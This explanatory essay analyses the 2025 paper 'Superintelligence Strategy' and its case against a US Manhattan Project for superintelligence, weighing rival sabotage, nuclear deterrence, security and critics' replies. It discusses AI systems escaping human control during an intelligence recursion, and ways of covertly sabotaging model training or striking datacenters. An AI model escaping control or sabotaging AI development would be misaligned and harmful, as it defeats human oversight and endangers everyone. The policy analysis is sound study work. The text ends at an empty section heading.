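# The Case Against a Manhattan Project for Superintelligence in "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025)

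## The proposed project and the paper's argument against it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 policy paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the United States should not launch a government crash project to build superintelligence. They reason that rival states would see the project as a bid for permanent dominance and sabotage it before it could succeed.

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers, when Nolan (2025) reported on the paper in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. In June 2025 Wang left to become Meta's chief AI officer and lead a new division called Superintelligence Labs. The move does not on its face contradict the paper, which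 argues against a state's bid for dominance and not against corporate research, but the same reasoning could also apply to a company that gets far enough ahead.

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its authors worry that a state that controlled a superintelligence could gain a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could dictate terms to all others, even nuclear powers. That would be hard, because nuclear powers have long lived under mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side keeps enough weapons safe from attack to retaliate devastatingly. To escape MAD, a state would probably need what the authors call a superweapon, an AI-made technology that undercuts a rival's ability to retaliate.

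"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a fast route to superintelligence that it calls an intelligence recursion, or recursion for short. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AIs design the next generation, whereas today people do the research with AI's help. The paper's example starts with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner then makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million researchers. Even if the recursion sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year.

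The authors doubt that anyone could control such a recursion. Safeguards on existing systems are only partly reliable, and nobody can test the later stages of a recursion without risking loss of control, in which an AI system escapes meaningful human control, including that of the state that built it. They write that loss of control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed.

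### Where the project comes from

The proposal that "Superintelligence Strategy" argues against came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its November 2024 annual report, the commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". It described AGI as systems that at least match people in every kind of thinking and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations.

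The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the top grade in the system the government uses under the Defense Production Act to move its own orders ahead of a supplier's other customers. The commission does not mention merging companies or moving the work to one site.

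Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a government project some months before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He did not expect outright nationalization and thought the arrangement might look like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He insisted that his main claim was a prediction and not a recommendation, but he also called the project the only sane option, which makes the two hard to separate.

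Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang credit their version of the project to the commission, but it is more vivid than anything the commission wrote. In it, the government uses the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where leading researchers work. Many of them would have to be Chinese citizens. The project's stated goal is to build superintelligence and gain a strategic monopoly.

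The use of the Defense Production Act traces back to the commission, although a priority rating only moves orders up a queue and does not gather the chips in one place. The goal of superintelligence roughly traces back to it too, since an AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task is close to the paper's definition of superintelligence. The secure location in Aschenbrenner's chapter, which ends with the line "See you in the desert, friends," resembles the compound.

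Only "Superintelligence Strategy" gives monopoly as the project's aim. The commission's closest statement is that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". Aschenbrenner goes further. He wants a clear lead over authoritarian powers and an American-led regime, enforced if necessary, to stop others from building superintelligence. But he would also offer to share the peaceful benefits with other countries, including non-democracies, and commit to not using superintelligence offensively against them.

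These differences matter because the argument depends on features that the commission left out. A compound in the desert is easy to find, and China could easily read a declared bid for monopoly as a threat. Federal contracts spread over a dozen companies would be harder to target, and their purpose would be less explicit. China might well object to the contracts too, but "Superintelligence Strategy" does not have to show this, because it describes a different version of the project.

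### The argument in steps

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against the project in a single paragraph and supports that argument elsewhere. The argument is as follows, with numbers added to mark its steps.

1. The project would be visible. Satellites could easily observe a facility of the necessary size.
2. Rivals would read it as a threat to their survival whether it succeeded or went out of control.
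3. Rivals could disable it, with means that run from hacking and insider tampering to missiles.
4. Rivals would therefore act against it, and would not wait to see how it turned out.
5. So the project would bring the United States escalation instead of security.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, presents this premise as a dilemma. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the state can undermine its rivals' security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A rival therefore has reason to interfere even without knowing which will happen. American assurances about safety do not remove that reason, because the United States could still use a perfectly safe superintelligence to undermine the rival's security.

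As stated, the dilemma covers only projects that build superintelligence. A project could instead spend its money and produce something useful but ordinary. "Superintelligence Strategy" answers that rivals must act before they know the result, so the attempt itself provokes them.

The fourth step follows less firmly than the word "therefore" implies. A rival that wants to stop the project and is able to may still judge that an attack on American soil is worse than waiting. It would have to weigh the danger of the project against the risk of retaliation by a nuclear power, a comparison the paragraph omits.

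Aschenbrenner already accepted much of the third premise. He expected that the project would need to protect its datacenters against sabotage "or outright attack", and that whoever ran it would have to fend off all-out attacks by the Chinese Communist Party. He saw this as a reason to put the government in charge, since no startup could provide that kind of protection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same threat but conclude that even a government could not provide that protection at an acceptable cost.

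### The outcome tree

"Superintelligence Strategy" also draws the possible results as a tree, starting from the decision to launch. One fork is whether China "maims" the project, the paper's word for any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to a strike on a datacenter. Other forks are which country outpaces the other, whether the recursion stays under control, and whether it yields a superweapon. Each path ends in "Crush China", "US Crushed", "Escalation" or "Omnicide", the last meaning the death of everyone.

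The caption follows one path from start to finish, the case the dilemma left out. China leaves the project alone, and the United States pulls ahead and keeps control of a recursion but gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Global power hardly shifts, yet China condemns the US bid for strategic monopoly as a severe escalation. The United States therefore suffers the diplomatic consequences of seeking dominance without achieving it.

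According to the caption, extreme escalation is the typical outcome and omnicide the worst foreseeable one. The branches carry no probabilities, so "typical" is the authors' judgment and can't be derived from the diagram. None of the four end points is a peaceful American lead, in which the United States builds superintelligence first, keeps control, and uses its position to settle matters on tolerable terms. An advocate of the project would say that this is the outcome in dispute. Because the tree begins with the project's launch, readers can't compare its outcomes with those of a world without the project, in which companies in both countries might race anyway.

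### The other strategies the authors reject

The project is one of three existing strategies that the paper rejects. Another, the hands-off strategy, would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters oppose export controls and want American companies to keep releasing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download. They maintain that AI helps defenders more than attackers. The authors believe AI helps attackers more in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they call the strategy neither credible nor coherent from a national security perspective.

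The moratorium strategy would halt AI development, either immediately or when tests detect a dangerous capability such as hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" objects that militaries want exactly those capabilities, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. It also argues that states will break moratorium treaties unless the threat of force backs them. Its own proposal for deterrence by sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to provide that threat.

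A table near the end of the paper sorts policies into low, medium and high control, and the authors recommend the medium option on every row. The AI Manhattan Project is listed under high control, where one state holds a monopoly on AI that can serve as a weapon. The medium option on that row is a "multipolar regime with responsible states", and the low option lets everyone have such AI, including rogue states. Pausing AI also falls under high control, on a different row, as does nationalization. Since the same column includes both racing to build AI and stopping its development, the label "control" may not explain much about either policy.

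### What Washington has done since

Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, before the paper appeared (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). President Trump had also announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure, but that was a private venture.

The largest federal program since then is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the program, which aims to build a central AI platform for scientific research using the national laboratories' computers and data. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Genesis is state-led, and one of its declared aims is American leadership in AI, but it is not the kind of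 project the paper argues against. It applies AI to science across many agencies and laboratories, rather than being a single attempt to build superintelligence before China does.

Official vocabulary has since made the question harder to interpret. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of September 29 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which in this usage covers all of AI, including lessons for schoolchildren. A few days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force. He described its task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America continues to lead the world, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). By that description, the force is a committee rather than a laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,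 leads it, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

Even so, the administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with the sentence "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and a promise to win it. A foreign ministry that takes "Super Intelligence" in its older sense will read this as something close to a declaration of the aim that the commission never wrote down. According to the paper, rivals' beliefs about a project matter as much as the project itself.

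*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the closest match outside government to the project the paper opposes. It studies how the country might secure and run a national project to gain a lasting advantage over the Chinese Communist Party. Its investigators found severe weaknesses in the security of American AI, including a dependence on Chinese-made data center components, and they want these fixed whether or not the government launches a project. They share the paper's alarm about sabotage but don't rule the project out.

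The 2026 calls for state ownership have a different motive. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to oligarchs controlling it. By June, such calls were common enough that the R Street Institute published a free-market reply, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nationalization would put a state in charge, as in the project that *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes. It would match the rest of that project only if the government then pooled the companies' chips and staff and tried to beat China to superintelligence.

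## Why a rival would want to stop the project

A rival has reason to fear the project whether or not the United States keeps control of what it builds. If it kept control, the United States would be the sole owner of a superintelligence, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare such an owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They worry less about any single weapon than about how quickly the owner could invent new ones. Its AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that guarantee a rival's nuclear retaliation, or run a missile defense good enough to stop that retaliation.

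If the United States loses control instead, the rival suffers from a gamble in which it had no say and stood to win nothing.

### How much risk officials might accept

Scientists on the original Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. According to "Superintelligence Strategy", Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that AI developers stay near Compton's figure. It warns that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control, at least 33,000 times Compton's limit, if the alternative was falling behind.

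*Superintelligence Strategy* places this episode after Germany's defeat, when caution was easy because no rival was left to beat. Compton's words don't fit that date well. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to the risk of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He apparently would have kept to his limit on that risk even in a race he might lose, which makes the contrast with AI officials sharper.

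Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could accept a double-digit risk without being reckless. In their example, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because building halves the chance of disaster.

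By the same standard, the American project is much worse for China. Beijing faces a 10% chance that the Americans lose control and a 90% chance that they succeed and dominate, and both outcomes are disasters for China.

### Why American promises would not help

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a promise from Washington to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure rivals such as Russia.

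The theory behind this comes from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", which "Superintelligence Strategy" cites. War harms both sides, so in principle there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach it. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its future power, but no higher authority can enforce the promise, and the state will have reason to demand more once it is strong. Even if it gives up everything in dispute today, that may not make up for what its rival expects to lose later. When the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses from fighting, the rival does better to fight before the shift happens.

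This can happen even if neither state is aggressive or badly informed. The rising state might gladly commit itself to restraint if it could. Fearon's account helps the case against the project in one respect. The congressional commission that proposed the project never named monopoly as its aim, but that omission matters less if the rival fears what the United States will be able to do rather than its stated aims.

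### The precedents

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives two historical examples of people considering preventive attack. In one, it says that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But in the late 1940s Russell mostly argued that the West should threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic weapons. His case shows that a thoughtful person can find the logic of preventive attack compelling, but it is poor evidence of how governments behave, because he was a philosopher with no power to order a strike.

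The other case, the US response to China's nuclear program, is better evidence. Between 1960 and 1964 US officials seriously considered crippling the program. Their options included air strikes, and the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

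Neither case led to an attack, even though the target had no nuclear weapons at the time. If China attacked an American project, it would be striking a stronger power with thousands of warheads. The precedents show that governments can have a motive to attack, but if anything they suggest that governments tend not to act on it. One difference supports the paper's argument: a Soviet or Chinese bomb threatened to end an American advantage, whereas a superintelligence might leave rival states unable to defend themselves at all, so they would have more to gain by stopping it.

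Governments have carried out preventive attacks outside AI. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their scheme to American action against Iran's nuclear development, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked war with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union rather than accept a shift in Soviet favor. That is a closer parallel, although Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike and the crisis ended in a bargain.

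### When sabotage would pay

A simple inequality shows what the rival's decision depends on. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper. The rival sabotages the project if

q × p × L > C

where q is the cut in the project's chance of completion, p is the chance that completion is disastrous for the rival, L is the loss the rival would then suffer, and C is the expected cost of retaliation. Both halves of the threat, American dominance and loss of control, go into p.

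If q = 0.3, p = 0.5 and L = 100, sabotage reduces the rival's expected losses by 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. The rival therefore acts if C is 10 but not if C is 20. With C at 20, it would act only if p were above two-thirds.

Even a threat to national survival doesn't settle whether the rival would act, because C is the chance of retaliation multiplied by the harm it would do, and that harm could be just as great. Suppose the rival's leaders think that nuclear war would be exactly as bad as American domination. The harm is then the same on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. However terrible domination would be, they act only if the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war is below q × p, which is 15% here.

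*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash for the research organization RAND, also examines what makes preventive war likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarizes it in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), and lists four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The inequality has no separate term for the last variable, but a belief that war is inevitable would lower C, because a state that expects war anyway loses less by starting one. RAND finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage.

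### Whether superintelligence would bring domination

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the inequality would often favor sabotage. In their April 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they start by questioning the premise that the first state to reach superintelligence would dominate the others. Capabilities might rise gradually, so that no country pulls far ahead. China could also steal the leading model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep its deterrent. They estimated that China was about six months behind the United States at the time.

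Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months would not stay small during a recursion. If research ran ten times faster, as in the original paper's example, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay adds that stealing the model is arguably a maiming attack too, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

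The visible gap is still small. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public American ones, though the leading labs also have stronger unreleased models. The reply therefore depends on a future recursion that speeds up sharply and does not level off soon.

Fearon himself raises a more damaging doubt in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys or move missile submarines into inland lakes. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a bomb already smuggled into the country. He points out that North Korea's economy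 is minuscule beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He thinks decisive wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify preemptive attacks.

The theorist whose logic the paper borrows thus doubts that AI would cause the shift in power on which that logic depends. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that a superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence but do not show how it would overcome these countermeasures.

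Even if Fearon is right, a rival may still have a motive to stop the project. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, so his argument doesn't address the fear of losing control of them. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent therefore has a motive to stop the project even if it is wrong.

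### Whether China's leaders see the danger

Whether a rival acts therefore depends partly on what its leaders believe, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they would be confident enough to act. Leaders would have to be nearly sure that another state was about to gain a decisive advantage, which is hard when their own AI is not far behind. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical.

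Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI or to prepare cyberattacks against its datacenters. This is plausible, but agencies prepare many attacks that leaders never order. They also say that many American security analysts understand the stakes and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert, but they cite no Chinese source to support this.

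The limited evidence about China is mixed. Katzke and Futerman cite studies of Chinese strategists, who hold that stability between nuclear powers depends on each remaining vulnerable to the other. On this view, a project meant to end American vulnerability would threaten that stability. But Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race. A government convinced that superintelligence would decide its survival would presumably be trying harder to build it.

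In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might instead be content to let the Americans build superintelligence first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would then destroy the research that China hoped to steal. He also thinks Beijing might doubt Washington's ability to control an AI built by a private lab. A government project would remove that doubt, which gives China a reason to find it more alarming than the companies' work.

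All of this is inference by outsiders, not testimony from Chinese officials about an American project. It provides much better support for the claim that China could come to see the project as a mortal threat than for the claim that China already would.

### Norms and retaliation

Attacking the project would also break a strong norm. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the world treats AI training as legitimate and a missile strike on a datacenter as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They consider sabotage self-defense because they see the bid for dominance as the act of aggression.

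"Superintelligence Strategy" may be right about where norms on attacking AI projects are heading, but they would have to change before an intelligence recursion begins. An openly declared American bid for monopoly would probably hasten that change, since a rival could cite the American government's own words to defend an attack.

A rival's fear of retaliation is harder to dismiss as a reason not to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would presumably be even more dangerous. China's leaders might accept a risk of American domination to avoid risking nuclear war.

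Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their scheme does not depend on retaliation, because a rival would sabotage the project to stop it, not to punish an earlier attack. That explains why the saboteur needs no provocation, but not why it would be unafraid of what the United States did next. One of their examples supports the objection. To show that vague threats can deter, they cite American generals' warnings that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and they observe that no rival seems interested in testing that threshold. If such warnings protect the power grid, they might protect the project too. The paper's defender in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay concedes that threatening all-out retaliation is a "plausible though destabilizing option" for a state that wants to shield its project.

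Katzke and Futerman give a better answer, which is that the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, so a rival might reasonably expect a limited cyber or conventional attack to stay limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Because the players had no real cities to lose, the game is better evidence that the reasoning for an attack is persuasive than that a government would act on it. A rival that does act has strong reason to start with sabotage that is hard to trace, provided that such sabotage works.

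### Why companies have not provoked the same response

"Superintelligence Strategy" states in its introduction that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aiming at superintelligence are already under way. No rival has bombed them. According to the argument against the government project, the attempt alone provokes sabotage, so it is fair to ask why these attempts have not.

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not treat ownership of a project as the trigger for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the recursion would clearly warrant disruption. A commenter who defended the paper in response to Wildeford and Delaney's essay emphasizes the capability gap between states, arguing that if both sides were confident the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. Ordinary training runs and chatbots would fall below either threshold. On this account, rivals have left the companies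 alone because none has yet started a full recursion or opened a large enough gap.

That answer is consistent, but it weakens the case against a government project in particular. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. A company that started one would provoke China just as a government would, and a government project might not provoke China if it stopped short of one. State involvement adds a declared purpose, more credible control over the result and, if the state gathers the chips in one compound, an easier target. Those features could make the danger arrive sooner, but they do not create it. An advocate of the project could reply that if a recursion is coming anyway, it should at least happen under military protection.

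### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the premises of those who favor a race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The race would then defeat its own purpose, they argue. A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might risk war to stop it. Loss of control would also become more likely, because an advantage is decisive only if capabilities rise too fast for others to catch up, and that speed leaves little time to develop safeguards. Slower progress would allow more time for safeguards but would also let rivals see defeat coming and intervene. Whoever controlled the system could also dominate Americans as easily as foreigners, which would endanger the liberal democracy that advocates of the race want to protect.

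Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thank Katzke for contributing to the draft of "Superintelligence Strategy", which helps explain the overlap between the two papers. The papers should not count as independent support for each other.

Advocates of the project face a problem whether or not superintelligence would bring dominance. If it would, rivals have a reason to attack the project. Fearon expects that it would not, in which case the project cannot deliver the monopoly that is supposed to justify it.

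Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the project might avoid a serious risk of war and reject each. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. The rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Or the rival might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and the United States has no reason to race either.

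This last reply works only against a defensive project. A government that wanted a strategic monopoly would have a reason to build whether or not anyone else was trying, and it would benefit from an inattentive rival. If China really is not racing, the United States could have such a rival, though probably not for long after Washington announced a crash program.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it expects the other to hold back, since 10 beats 2, and race if it expects the other to race, since 1 beats 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. On this view, the two states need a way to verify each other's restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert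 and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear the same race but do not expect restraint to last without a threat of force.

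## Whether sabotage could stop the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rival to begin with spying, which wouldn't slow the project but would help the rival choose targets. Insiders or hackers could then secretly sabotage a model's training so that it performs worse than its builders hoped. The builders might blame bad luck, since training is unpredictable even without interference. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack the project's computers, power or cooling, then fire missiles at the datacenter, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

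A rival could also cut off the project's supplies instead of attacking its compound. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. In early 2025, almost all the capacity for packaging advanced AI chips, the step that joins processors to their memory, was in Taiwan. An attack there would hurt the project without striking American territory, which might make retaliation less likely.

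### Why the project would be hard to protect

Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Everyone they asked agreed that the United States could not hide such a project, as Katzke and Futerman also argue.

The project would also depend on people whom a rival could pressure. According to "Superintelligence Strategy", Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. The main worry is coercion rather than disloyalty. If a researcher visited family in China, officials might demand confidential results before allowing a return flight. Many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. If the project excluded these people, they would take their skills abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move somewhere isolated. The Harrises are more hopeful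 about the move, because many researchers see superintelligence as a calling and would accept a remote site and close surveillance to work on it.

No current defense can protect an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, so the project might go underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that this would take three to five times as long as a standard build and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer below ground would be a hard engineering problem, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the facility, and a rival would have years to sabotage its construction.

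"Superintelligence Strategy" gives no source or calculation for either estimate. Even if both are right, the money is less of an obstacle than the time. The Harrises cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, so a determined government could probably find a similar sum, but it could not easily shorten the delay. If a standard datacenter takes a year and a half to build, the underground version would take four and a half to seven and a half years.

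### How security slows research

A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights defined five security levels. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 their top-priority operations. A security expert told the Harrises that level 4 would take at least one and a half to two years and a massive investment. Level 5 would almost certainly require new datacenters. Both levels cover only the theft of model weights, so a missile could still destroy the building of a project that met them.

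Security also slows daily work. Staff would go through long background checks, hand over their phones for inspection and work on isolated networks without much of the open-source software they rely on. If, for example, the project started six months ahead but these measures made its research 20% slower than its rival's, it would lose its lead after two and a half years.

The Harrises accept this trade-off but think weak security does more harm. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab and can copy whatever the labs discover, in which case the United States has no real lead to lose. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends protecting AI companies against terrorists and rogue insiders but not trying to shut out a superpower, which it considers implausible and self-defeating. It would rather have the United States compete with China in making chips and drones.

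### The case that sabotage only delays

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He does not want the project to succeed, but in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) he doubts that sabotage would stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and would probably notice interference. They could then restart from the last good copy and lose only some of their progress.

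*America's Superintelligence Project* credits Hendrycks himself with the related point that a destructive attack on a datacenter might temporarily stop a state from improving its best model but would not destroy the model, because a copy of the weights is fairly easy to preserve.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, as a model of covert sabotage. Abecassis points out that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects an attack on AI hardware to face similar difficulties, since different organizations run different kinds of chips at many sites and could cut the power before the damage spread. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles and drones. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild a destroyed datacenter or move training elsewhere.

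These arguments apply better to today's AI companies than to the project, which would gather its chips in one compound and so be an obvious target. The government could spread the project over several campuses instead, but intelligence specialists told the Harrises that the communication links between campuses would be too vulnerable, even on dedicated fiber.

Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act out an AI race between governments. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He has yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development.

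None of this is strong evidence. Abecassis calls the exercises "obviously a limited sample" and does not say how many he has seen. The people who run such exercises also decide how much damage each attack does, so the results partly reflect their assumptions. Stuxnet is a single case, and its makers designed it to stay hidden, whereas a government that expected to lose everything might not care about secrecy. His point about saved copies is stronger because it is based on how developers already work, although to pick a clean copy they would have to know when the tampering began.

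### Whether delay is enough

If sabotage rarely prevents completion, q in the earlier inequality is small, and a rival has less reason to risk retaliation. But in a race, delaying the project by more than its lead can help the rival as much as stopping it would.

The best available estimate of the delay comes from a datacenter that the Harrises visited in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One of the operators described a strike that would cost less than $30,000 and disable a $2 billion facility. When the visitors asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." That delay would erase the six-month American lead that Wildeford and Delaney estimated, even if every saved copy of the model survived.

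The repair time is one man's estimate for one building, and the Harrises redacted the details others would need to check it. They also say that simple additions costing a few hundred thousand dollars would block the attack. The United States could meanwhile strike back at Chinese datacenters. Both countries would then slow down, and the gap might stay about the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Abecassis that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that keeps racing, because the state has to spend heavily on hardening its project against attack. Those resources come out of its research budget even if nobody attacks.

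This is a retreat from the original paper, which told states to expect rivals to disable such a project before it neared completion. The weaker claim may still be enough for the case against the project, because the project is meant to reach superintelligence well ahead of China and fails if it gets there at the same time or later. But a delay would reassure China much less than disabling the project would, since China would still eventually face an American superintelligence.

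### The same weakness as a reason to build

The Harrises see the same vulnerabilities but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think sabotage is just as likely if private companies build superintelligence, so avoiding a government project would not avoid the danger. Some of their interviewees, including former officers of the National Security Agency, thought the most likely outcome of the current course was that an American company would get close to superintelligence, China would steal the model and sabotage the company's work, and Chinese developers would finish building it. The Harrises argue that only the government has the intelligence and the authority to prevent this.

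They want new datacenters far from cities, American-made components, and a counterintelligence team that disrupts Chinese projects from the first day. Because perfect security is impossible, they also want attacks to be traceable, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. Sabotaging China's AI projects while protecting America's own would give Beijing further reason to attack.

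Wildeford and Delaney sketch a similar alternative without endorsing it. The United States would harden its AI development, hide its progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. China would know that the project existed but not when or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this plan risky, though not obviously riskier than a standoff in which neither side has made clear what it would attack. The plan would also preserve the chance of a decisive American victory.

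Supporters of a hardened project must assume that the government can finish the security work before superintelligence arrives, and that China will not attack during construction. The Harrises' own evidence casts doubt on the first assumption. They report that nobody can retrofit existing datacenters to the necessary standard, that secure AI chips need new designs, and that moving the supply chain out of China will take years. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to final installation. But in April 2025 they warned that the country might have to start construction within months.

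Opponents of the project have to assume that hardening it against sabotage would take longer than the time left before superintelligence, or would use up the lead it is meant to protect. That is plausible if superintelligence is two or three years away. If it is fifteen years away, the government could build underground and replace its Chinese suppliers, and the paper's claim that nobody can protect the project would be much weaker. But there would also be little reason for a crash program with that much time.

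### Evidence from 2026

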